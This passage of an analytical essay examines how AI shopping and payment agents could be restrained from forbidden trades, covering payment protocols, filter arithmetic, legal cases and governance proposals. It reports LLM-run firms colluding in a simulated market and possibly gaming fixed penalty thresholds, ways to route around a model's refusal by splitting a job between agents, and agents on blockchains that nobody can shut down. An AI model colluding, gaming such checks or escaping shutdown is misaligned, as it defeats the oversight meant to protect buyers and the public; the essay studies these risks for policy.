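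Unlike AP2, x402 relies on the buyer's own software to keep to a budget. An agent can also use an AP2 mandate to authorise an x402 payment.

### What each layer can stop

| Layer | Information available | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training and written rules | The instruction and the conversation | Its own agent's part in the deal | The user can choose another model |
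| The user's mandate | Approved items, shops and amounts | Purchases the user didn't approve | The user may want the forbidden trade |
| The marketplace | Listings, messages and accounts | A listing or a transfer | Agents can trade elsewhere |
| The payment network | Amount, time and payee or address | The payment | The same payment could be for anything |
| Later audit | Whatever records someone kept | Future trades, through penalties | Offenders can drop their identities |

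An agent's model has the most information about what a deal means, because its input includes both Ruth's instruction and the broker's messages. A developer can train it to refuse. But Ruth could switch to a rival's model, or to an open model that somebody has retrained to comply. She could also split the job between two agents. If one finds the date and the other pays an invoice for "consulting", the paying agent has no information that would lead it to refuse. AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

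Mandates protect Ruth from her agent much more than they protect other patients from her, because she decides what goes into them. Anyone can define a new type of limit for AP2 by specifying its name, its format and how to check it, so a government could require one that excludes medical appointments. The broker would still do the checking. AP2 also wouldn't have prevented the sale of Dana's medal, since it requires the buyer's approval but not the owner's.

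These checks may also not be separate, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows one company to play several or all of the roles. A shop could process its own payments, for example, and the maker of an agent could hold its users' card details.

Governments have tried to stop forbidden trades through payment networks. A US law of 2006 told banks and card companies to block payments for illegal online gambling, which they identified largely by a code for each merchant's type of business. In 2011 prosecutors accused the operators of three large poker sites of disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of golf balls and jewellery from shops that didn't exist. The poker companies had to set up fake merchants and find banks to process the payments. Agents could do much of that work, and on x402 a new address costs practically nothing. Payment networks also can't stop barter, which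 involves no payment.

An audit can bring together evidence that nobody had at the time of the sale. AP2 is designed to support this. Its two mandates and their receipts show what Ruth approved, what the broker sold and what she paid. But AP2 was designed with disputes in mind, in which somebody complains, and Ruth, Dana and the broker are all happy with the sale. An investigator who suspected them would have to get the order from the broker or from Ruth's agent, and AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving it to others.

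### Why an accurate filter can be useless

AI agents make many tiny payments. x402 had handled about 160 million of them by June 2026, up from 100 million at the end of March, according to The Defiant's *Brian Armstrong says Coinbase processes $1T in stablecoin payments annually*. International Business Times gives 160 million as the total for June alone, probably by mistake, since Forkast reports the same figure for the past year. Coinbase says its own facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, or about 28 cents each. The investment firm Keyrock put all agents' payments over a year at $73 million, compared with $14.5 trillion for Visa, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

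Suppose that agents come to make 160 million payments a month, and that one in 10,000 is for something forbidden. Suppose also that a filter flags 99% of the forbidden payments and passes 99% of the others.

| | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 16,000 | 159,984,000 |
| Flagged | 15,840 | 1,599,840 |
| Passed | 160 | 158,384,160 |

The filter catches nearly every forbidden payment, but only about 1% of the payments it flags are forbidden. If it blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 1.6 million legitimate purchases a month. If people reviewed the flags instead, at a minute each and $30 an hour, each review would cost 50 cents, more than the average payment.

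The filter would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 legitimate payments for half of the payments it flags to be forbidden ones. That is hard to achieve when it sees only an amount and an address. Even 99% is optimistic, because sellers of forbidden things will keep changing their methods until their payments pass.

The same filter would work much better where forbidden trades are concentrated. If one in 20 of the 10,000 medical appointments listed on a website were an illegal sale, a filter that is 99% accurate both ways would catch 495 of the 500 illegal listings and wrongly flag 95 of the legal ones. This is a good reason to look for forbidden sales at the clinic or on the marketplace, where the filter can also read the listing, rather than among everybody's payments.

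Another approach is to inspect a small random sample of sales and punish offenders heavily. If a broker earns $10 from each illegal sale and an inspector checks one sale in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to make selling unprofitable. But a broker won't pay the penalty if it has put down no deposit and can return under a new name.

### Governance graphs

Price-fixing is easier to police than a sale of appointments because it changes prices and quantities that everyone can see. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses this visibility to test whether penalties restrain AI agents better than written rules do.

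Their simulated market had two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly made one product and faced little competition in it. Language models ran the firms, in three pairings of a model with itself and three pairings of different models, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pairing played 15 times under each of these conditions:

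- **No rules:** the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- **A written ban:** every agent's prompt prohibited collusion and market division, but nobody enforced this.
- **Enforcement:** a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another, set out penalties that software then applied.

In the governance graph, a firm starts as active. Signs of collusion can lead to a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm can return to good standing by waiting or by competing properly for a while. Ordinary code checks the public data for four such signs, including one firm dominating a product and both firms changing their output in the same direction at once. Because no language model is involved in this check, an agent can't avoid a fine through persuasion.

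The basic condition for deterrence is pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss from that penalty. If dividing the market brings in an extra $300 a round and the software penalizes it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
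| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Two Grok agents colluded less under the ban, but the average collusion level of two GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In Garra's pricing experiment, described earlier, a warning did reduce collusion, perhaps because the agents learned from it that someone was watching.

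These results are encouraging, but the governance graph restrained the agents more than it deterred them. The software issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, so some of the effect may come from these reminders rather than the fines.

It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The experiment measured collusion by how far the firms divided the market, and the penalties targeted much the same thing, so agents could learn to stay just under the thresholds while still keeping output low. Lower profits suggest that the agents did more than this, but fines account for part of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds and that two firms in a simple market are a narrow test.

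A governance graph would be less effective against a trade that people object to because of what is sold. No one could tell from the public price of appointments that Dana sold hers. The penalties could still work if the software had access to private records, such as the clinic's bookings.

### Building a separate economy for agents

In the paper with the example of two assistants competing for a holiday booking, Tomašev and colleagues propose designing the agent economy as a sandbox, a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other. Its most important feature is permeability, meaning how much events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that without deliberate design, agents will trade in the human economy, where their mistakes could spread quickly. They compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading seems to have caused a sudden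 collapse in share prices.

A completely sealed sandbox would be useless, according to the paper, because agents have to get something for the people they work for. Partial separation is also difficult, since no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is.

One way to control the boundary is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of this currency to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should pass his envy test, which means nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

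If everyone had 100 credits a year for medical appointments, however rich they were, Ruth could spend 70 on an early date for her rash, and Dana could save hers for a year when she needed them.

Something like this already works for food. Since 2005 Feeding America, a network of US food banks, has given its members an artificial currency to bid for donated food. Food banks that serve more poor people get more of the currency. A food bank with plenty of potatoes can save its currency for cereal, and a richer one can't use cash to outbid it. But Feeding America deals with a few hundred organisations that it knows well. If millions of patients had credits, their agents would soon find buyers for spare credits, and Dana could sell 70 of hers to a millionaire for $40, which would be a disguised sale of an appointment.

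One possible remedy, drawn from the community currencies that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, is to forbid or strictly limit conversion of the currency. They also suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, so that nobody can claim more than one allowance. Neither measure makes bidders fully equal, because a better agent will spend the same 100 credits more cleverly and people with no agent might not bid at all.

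The paper proposes three levels of oversight to enforce rules at the speed agents trade. Automated overseers monitor the market, apply simple rules and flag anything suspicious. Automated adjudicators then gather more evidence and can temporarily freeze a transaction or an account. Human experts handle only cases that are new, complicated or especially important.

Tiers can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example above, the first filter flags 15,840 forbidden payments and about 1.6 million others. If an adjudicator is also 99% accurate, it passes about 15,680 forbidden payments and 16,000 others to human reviewers. About half of the cases they see are forbidden payments, and at ten minutes each, 33 full-time reviewers could handle them. This works only if the adjudicator makes different mistakes from the first filter, so it must look at new evidence, such as the agents' messages. It also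 has to act before the money moves, because an x402 payment settles in about a second and can't be reversed.

The paper also proposes that agents carry verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates. A marketplace could certify that an agent had completed 500 sales honestly, and a regulator could revoke the certificate if the agent later cheated. Governments might make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. Agents would then have something to lose, which the penalties discussed above require.

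Registration and record-keeping threaten privacy, so the paper recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could prove that it has at least $80 for Dana's bicycle without disclosing its total budget, or that its user is over 18 without giving a name. Each proof is only as reliable as the data behind it, so someone trustworthy still has to certify the user's age.

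But proofs can also hide what an overseer needs to know. The paper calls for proofs that look new each time, so that observers can't link an agent's activities. Someone who used them to buy a thousand votes would appear to be a thousand separate buyers. The rules would have to require further proof, for example that the buyer hasn't bought a vote before.

### Tornado Cash and the limits of blocking

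Most of these proposals assume that a person or company can refuse a transaction, which may be impossible on an open blockchain. The US government discovered this with Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that makes money hard to trace. Users deposit a standard amount into a pool and later withdraw it to a new address. To withdraw, they provide a zero-knowledge proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one, so an observer can't match the withdrawal to a particular deposit.

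In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use its contracts, even for innocent reasons such as donating to Ukraine privately. The project's website went offline, and Circle, the company that issues USDC, froze the USDC at the sanctioned addresses.

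The contracts kept running because their developers had given up the power to change or stop them. Many of the operators that add new blocks of transactions to Ethereum began to exclude anything involving Tornado Cash, and by November 2022 nearly 80% of new blocks came through these operators. But a transaction needs only one operator to accept it. With a new block every 12 seconds and one block in five open to it, a Tornado Cash payment took about a minute on average to be included. If 99% of blocks had excluded it, the average wait would have been about 20 minutes.

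Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use of Tornado Cash fell immediately after the sanctions and stayed lower, although it never stopped. Many people presumably left because they didn't want to break the law or receive money that exchanges would refuse, and those who stayed probably cared least about either.

A federal appeals court then ruled against the sanctions in November 2024. It held that the law let the Treasury block a foreign person's property, and that contracts nobody can own or control aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one of money laundering in 2024, and in 2025 a New York jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the more serious charges.

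In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that cryptocurrency makes AI agents harder to restrain. Ordinary money passes through banks, which must identify their customers and can halt a payment or freeze an account. On a blockchain, an agent can create an address without giving anyone's name, pay anyone, and set up contracts that nobody can cancel. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme. If the agent itself runs on a decentralised network, there may be no way to shut down either the scheme or the agent, and no one to prosecute.

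An agent could do this even without a malicious owner. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent with a badly specified goal might seek it in ways nobody intended.

Marino and Juels accept that some control remains where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and where a company holds the keys to a wallet. They correctly point out that agents could use exchanges with lax checks, or mixers such as Tornado Cash. But they go too far in claiming that nobody can ever freeze an account on a blockchain. Agents usually pay in USDC, which Circle can freeze at any address. Coinbase's facilitator also declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, although an agent can use a different facilitator. A public ledger records every transfer permanently, which can make crimes easier to investigate than if the money had gone through a dozen foreign banks.

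These controls would hardly affect a trade like Ruth's. Nobody puts a broker on a sanctions list for selling a doctor's appointment, and Circle cannot tell that the $40 paid for one. The controls are more useful against a large, known offender that eventually wants to spend its money.

Marino and Juels also recommend building kill switches into smart contracts. A switch would let someone stop a harmful contract, and because that person would control the contract, the appeals court's reasoning might no longer protect it from sanctions. Someone who plans a pyramid scheme will leave the switch out, but exchanges could refuse money from contracts without one, which would at least make the scheme less profitable.

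## Who decides what agents may trade

Companies already set many of the limits on what agents may trade, and it isn't always clear who could overrule them. If an exchange refused money from contracts without a kill switch, it would be making a rule for millions of people who never voted on it.

### Who sets the limits now

Governments have written few rules specifically for agents. In August 2026 International Business Times reported that the US government had issued no rules of its own on how agents pay. Courts therefore apply older laws, as in Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, because Amazon hadn't authorised the agent, regardless of what the agent's users had agreed to. On 4 August a federal appeals court lifted the order.

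According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges thought Amazon would probably lose under the federal anti-hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's machine and sent back instructions, so it never contacted Amazon directly. A court might rule differently on an agent that visits shops from its maker's servers.

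Amazon tried again to block Perplexity's agent and lost in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon can still sue over its terms of service. Two civil liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, also had a small say by filing a brief against Amazon's reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

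But the ruling doesn't require marketplaces to let agents in. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* that Amazon still blocked outside agents completely in November, while Shopify had opened a billion listings to them.

eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to forbid "buy-for-me agents" and anything else that tries to place orders "without human review", unless eBay gives permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the old and new wording. The old agreement already banned all automated access without permission, so eBay mostly made an existing rule explicit. In November, a man who had Muse compile a daily list of watches for sale on eBay found that it could no longer read the listings, although he wasn't using it to place orders. eBay said it had no blanket ban but didn't explain why Muse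 had lost access.

Payment companies can stop a trade in shops they don't own. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, urged them to act against games that depict rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, then removed many adult games and added a rule that games must meet the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to the brand. A developer whose lawful game had been removed could hardly tell whose decision to contest.

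The payment protocol x402 now belongs to a standards body, the x402 Foundation. It started work in July 2026 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists 40 members, of which 17 are premier members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Stripe and Coinbase. Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, each premier member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one member of the board. The 18 general members share a single seat, and the board picks who fills it. The other five members pay nothing and have no seat. Premier members therefore hold 17 of the 18 votes, and no consumer group appears on the membership list.

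The charter gives the board no say over technical decisions and contains no rule about what people may buy. But the board can set up programmes to certify that software conforms to the standard. If such a programme required honest descriptions of goods, and Visa and Stripe accepted only certified software, agents could need certified software to trade.

AI developers set limits through usage policies and written rules for how their models behave. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services for real-money gambling, which is legal in many places. Users can add their own limits, like the $5 cap Mikaela set in Project Deal.

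| Who sets the limit | Who can appeal | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and legislatures | The parties, to a higher court; voters, at the next election | People who can afford to move or to trade abroad |
| eBay | A user, mostly through individual arbitration, which only new users could opt out of under the February agreement | Buyers, quite easily; sellers, at the cost of losing eBay's buyers |
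| Card networks and processors | Shops, through their processor or bank; the makers of the goods have no contract with the network | Very few shops, since most customers pay by card |
| The x402 Foundation | Members, through the board | Anyone willing to use another protocol |
| OpenAI | A user, to OpenAI itself | A user, to a rival or an open model |
| The user | She can change her own instructions; people her trades harm have no appeal to her | The other party can refuse a deal; outsiders can't |

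Being able to leave is a good protection for someone who wants a trade and can't make it, but it doesn't help people who want a trade stopped. If Dana's neighbours dislike the sale of votes, switching to another agent won't stop it.

### What voters would allow

If a country's laws reflected what its people accept, a developer could claim popular support for agents that follow local law. In *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, Roth and Wang (2020) surveyed 2,225 people in Germany, Spain, the Philippines and the United States to test whether laws match public opinion.

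Everyone read three stories about Maria, a married mother in the Philippines, and James and Erica, a couple from a rich country. In one, the couple pay Maria a year's average income to carry their child, because Erica doesn't want a pregnancy to interrupt her modelling career. In another, James is unmarried and regularly pays Maria for sex. In the third, each woman gives a kidney to the other's husband, and the savings to James's insurer cover the Filipino couple's surgery.

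At least three-quarters of respondents in every country would allow the kidney exchange, and smaller majorities would allow the surrogacy. This was true both where the law permitted these trades and where it didn't. Only in Germany did a clear majority want the prostitution to be legal. Respondents also rated how ethical each exchange was, from 0 to 100:

| | Germany | Spain | Philippines | United States |
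|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global kidney exchange | 70 (banned) | 60 (banned) | 63 (legal) | 72 (legal) |
| Surrogacy | 45 (banned) | 46 (banned) | 55 (legal) | 62 (legal) |
| Prostitution | 47 (legal) | 38 (legal) | 35 (banned) | 38 (banned) |

On average, Germans and Spaniards rate surrogacy slightly below the middle of the scale, yet most would allow it. Some people apparently don't want to ban everything they have ethical doubts about.

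Support for a trade was higher where it was legal, by 19 percentage points for surrogacy, 17 for prostitution and 11 for kidney exchange, after adjusting for factors such as age, income and religion. This may be because laws shape attitudes or the other way around. People under 35 were no more permissive than older people, so Roth and Wang doubt that the bans are left over from a time when most people supported them.

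Perhaps the bans survive because their supporters care more. Roth told Thought Economics that opponents of paying kidney donors feel strongly, while most people who favour payment rarely think about it. He thinks a candidate who campaigned for payment would lose votes, but that legislators could still pass it once in office. For kidney exchange, however, the survey found the opposite. Among Americans, 83% of those who would allow it held their view strongly, compared with 61% of those who wouldn't. Roth and Wang suspect that small professional or religious groups influence the law while most people give it little attention. That fits their results, but a survey of the general public can't confirm it.

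The survey is a reason to distrust legislators' claims to speak for the public on these trades. It is a weaker reason to decide them by referendum. Roth and Wang warn that people might vote differently after a campaign in which each side framed the question its own way. All the respondents also read about the kidney exchange last, right after prostitution, which may have made the exchange look better. And in a referendum people can ban a trade without giving up anything themselves, as most Californians did with horse meat. A developer may be right to have its agents follow local law, but it is then deferring to legislators and can't assume that the public agrees with them.

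### One trade under two laws

Suppose Elena and her husband live in Madrid, and her agent finds Kate, a Californian willing to be their surrogate for $60,000. The women's agents agree on terms within an hour. California enforces surrogacy contracts, but Spanish law treats them as void. Should the agents be able to close the deal?

#### Elected bodies

A ban takes away some of Elena's freedom, so she should be able to vote out the people who impose it. A company doesn't have the authority to impose one, even if its policies are sensible. Legislatures can also hear from people who would never be party to a deal, and compensate those who lose from a new rule.

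But two legislatures have a claim to decide this, and Spain can't do much to Kate. It could refuse to recognise Elena as the mother, but that would punish the child too. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France for refusing to recognise a man as the legal father of his biological twins, who were born to a Californian surrogate. When Roth and Wang wrote, hundreds of Spanish couples were stuck abroad trying to bring their children home.

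Italy went further in 2024 and made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate abroad. A similar law in Spain might deter Elena before there is a child to consider. The United States already prosecutes Americans who buy sex from children abroad, even where it is legal, and hardly anyone objects because the harm is so severe. But a Spanish ban on surrogacy abroad would punish Elena for something that Kate's government considers a legitimate job.

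#### Individuals and their agents

Krier would leave more of the decision to the two women. In his scheme, the law limits what an agent may do, the provider's terms limit it further, and the user's wishes guide it within those limits. A provider may refuse to handle surrogacy, but its customers can then switch to another. Elena and Kate know far more about their own lives than any legislator does, and a good agent could tell each of them what could go wrong.

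Krier would settle commercial matters, such as delivery routes, by payment. For community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he wants everyone to have an equal vote, so that rich people can't buy the result. This division is appealing but hard to apply, even to his own examples. In the same essay, a developer may put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood if it pays the homeowners enough, although the building affects the neighbourhood's character. Surrogacy is even harder to classify, because Kate may regard it as work, while a Spanish opponent regards it as a question about what any society should let people buy.

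Somebody has to decide which kind of matter it is before the agents start bargaining. Krier leaves the starting rights to democratic politics, so the decision goes back to legislatures. He doesn't say who would vote on a trade between countries. If Spaniards and Californians voted together, the Spaniards could outvote the Californians on what Californian women may do, because Spain has more people.

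#### Communities with different rules

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society of many communities, each with its own rules, that people could join or leave. In such a society, people who disagree about what money should buy would not have to fight over a single rule. Researchers could also compare the results of different rules, as they did with drug deaths in British Columbia and other provinces.

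How well this works depends on how easily Elena can change communities. If she can join California's as easily as she installs an app, the Spanish rule will bind only people who already agree with it. If she has to emigrate, she is in much the same position as any citizen who dislikes a law, and richer people will find it easier to leave. Nozick's scheme must also account for the child, who chose neither community.

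#### Licensed private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private regulators, and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better ways of reaching those outcomes, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed. Governments have trouble hiring enough experts and acting quickly, so this approach could suit markets where agents make thousands of trades a minute. One regulator could also hold licences in several countries.

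Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before 2008, credit rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A government can guard against this if it can measure results, such as how much AI agents overcharge or how often they commit fraud.

But Spain and California disagree about the outcome itself. A regulator licensed by both could check that Kate had her own lawyer and a medical examination, but it couldn't tell her agent whether a woman may carry a child for money.

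#### An institution that agents can consult

Hadfield's wider work explains why agents need someone to decide what they may trade. When people leave a gap in a contract, a court can fill it, and the parties usually have some idea how the court would rule. An agent needs something similar when its user asks for "a surrogate we can afford" and doesn't mention the law. Hadfield and Koh treat how to design this legal infrastructure as an open problem.

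In earlier work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, Hadfield argued that law depends on a recognised institution that classifies conduct as acceptable or not. Ordinary people do much of the enforcing, so they need to agree on what to punish. This fits Roth's explanation of why hitmen get caught. In 2024, Hadfield and colleagues designed simulated agents that learned which of several institutions their group treated as authoritative. These agents coordinated their punishments better and did better on average.

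Elena's and Kate's agents would find two authorities, each accepted in its own country. Courts have long dealt with such conflicts. They often apply foreign law to a contract, but refuse when the result would violate their own country's basic public policy. An agent could look up both laws and predict what each court would do. It would then have to tell Elena that a Californian court would uphold the contract and a Spanish one wouldn't.

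#### Citizens' panels

A developer could also ask ordinary people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. A panel that meets in person can do more, because its members have time to question experts and don't need to win an election. The 99 citizens in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent months on abortion and recommended legalising it, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

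The Irish assembly only gave advice, and the voters made the decision. When a panel advises a developer, no public vote follows, and the developer can choose the question and ignore the answer. A panel of Spaniards and Californians might settle on a compromise such as Britain's, where the law recognises surrogacy but allows surrogates to be paid only their expenses. That could be useful advice to both legislatures, but neither Spain nor California has authorised the panel to decide for it.

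#### Whom the ban protects

Spain's claim to decide depends on what its ban is for. If the ban is meant to protect surrogates, California's legislature has a better claim to decide what protection Kate needs, because she is a Californian. If it is meant to protect the child, Spain has a stronger claim, because the child will grow up there. If Spaniards think that nobody should buy a pregnancy, they have some claim over Elena as a buyer but very little over Kate.

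The developer of Elena's agent has the weakest claim to settle this, but the agent still has to do something. It should refuse trades that nearly every country condemns, such as the sale of a child. Where countries disagree, as they do about surrogacy, the agent could show Elena both countries' laws and leave any contract to her and her lawyers. That would respect Spain's authority over its residents better than quietly closing the deal, and it wouldn't extend Spain's ban to Kate.

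### Changing a rule later

Societies have changed their minds about interest, life insurance and IVF, and they will probably change their minds about some trades between agents. Roth told Thought Economics that economists should help design rules that people can revise as they learn more.

Some of today's rules are easy to revise. eBay posted its ban on agents that make purchases a month before it took effect, and revised the agreement again in June (Morton 2026, in *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026*). The x402 Foundation can amend its charter with two-thirds of the board's votes, currently 12 of 18, and the Linux Foundation's approval. A refusal a developer has trained into a model is harder to trace. Perhaps nobody wrote it down as a rule, so people who would want to change it may not know it exists.

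If capable agents had existed in 1975 and their developers had trained them to refuse any help with IVF, doctors and patients who relied on agents would have found it much harder to start using it. Without seeing healthy babies born through IVF, the public would have had less reason to reconsider its opposition, and the developers could have cited that opposition to justify the refusals.

People don't obey bans perfectly, and what they do despite a ban sometimes shows that it was a mistake. American hospitals were already performing kidney exchanges when Congress confirmed that they were legal. Vote swapping reached the courts, which protected it, because someone had built websites for it. If every agent obeys a rule perfectly, nobody brings a test case, and we have little evidence about what would happen without the rule.

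The number of people a single mistake affects also matters. Hadfield and Koh note that errors by shopping agents don't distort market prices if the market is large and the errors are independent and average to zero. But if a few models serve most of the world, an outdated refusal in one of them affects millions of people at once, and other people's agents don't offset it. Permissions can also be hard to undo. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change it, so they couldn't have tightened its rules even if everyone had wanted them to.

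Krier hopes that rules will adjust continuously, and writes that governance will shift "from statute to thermostat". Agents would keep updating the price of noise or parking, while basic property rights stayed stable so that people could plan. This could work for noise, because people can tell their agents when it bothers them. It is less suitable for forbidden trades. If agents learn what people accept by watching how people behave, and people can do only what their agents allow, the agents may never detect a change in attitudes.

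Most bans would be better kept in a dated public list that agents consult before they trade than trained into the model. Each entry could list who can change it and when it expires. British Columbia's drug policy had a three-year limit, so the province had to decide whether to seek an extension. Developers could also publish how many trades of each kind their agents refused, which would give people some idea of how much trade each ban was preventing. A legislature could also allow a trade in one region first, as long as somebody recorded the results.

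If the list of banned trades is easy to change, lobbies can change it easily too. A government that wrongly lifted a ban on selling medical appointments could restore it the following year, but if it lifted the ban on buying votes, the buyers might soon control the legislature that would have to restore it. Bans that protect people's ability to change the rules should therefore be harder to repeal than other bans.
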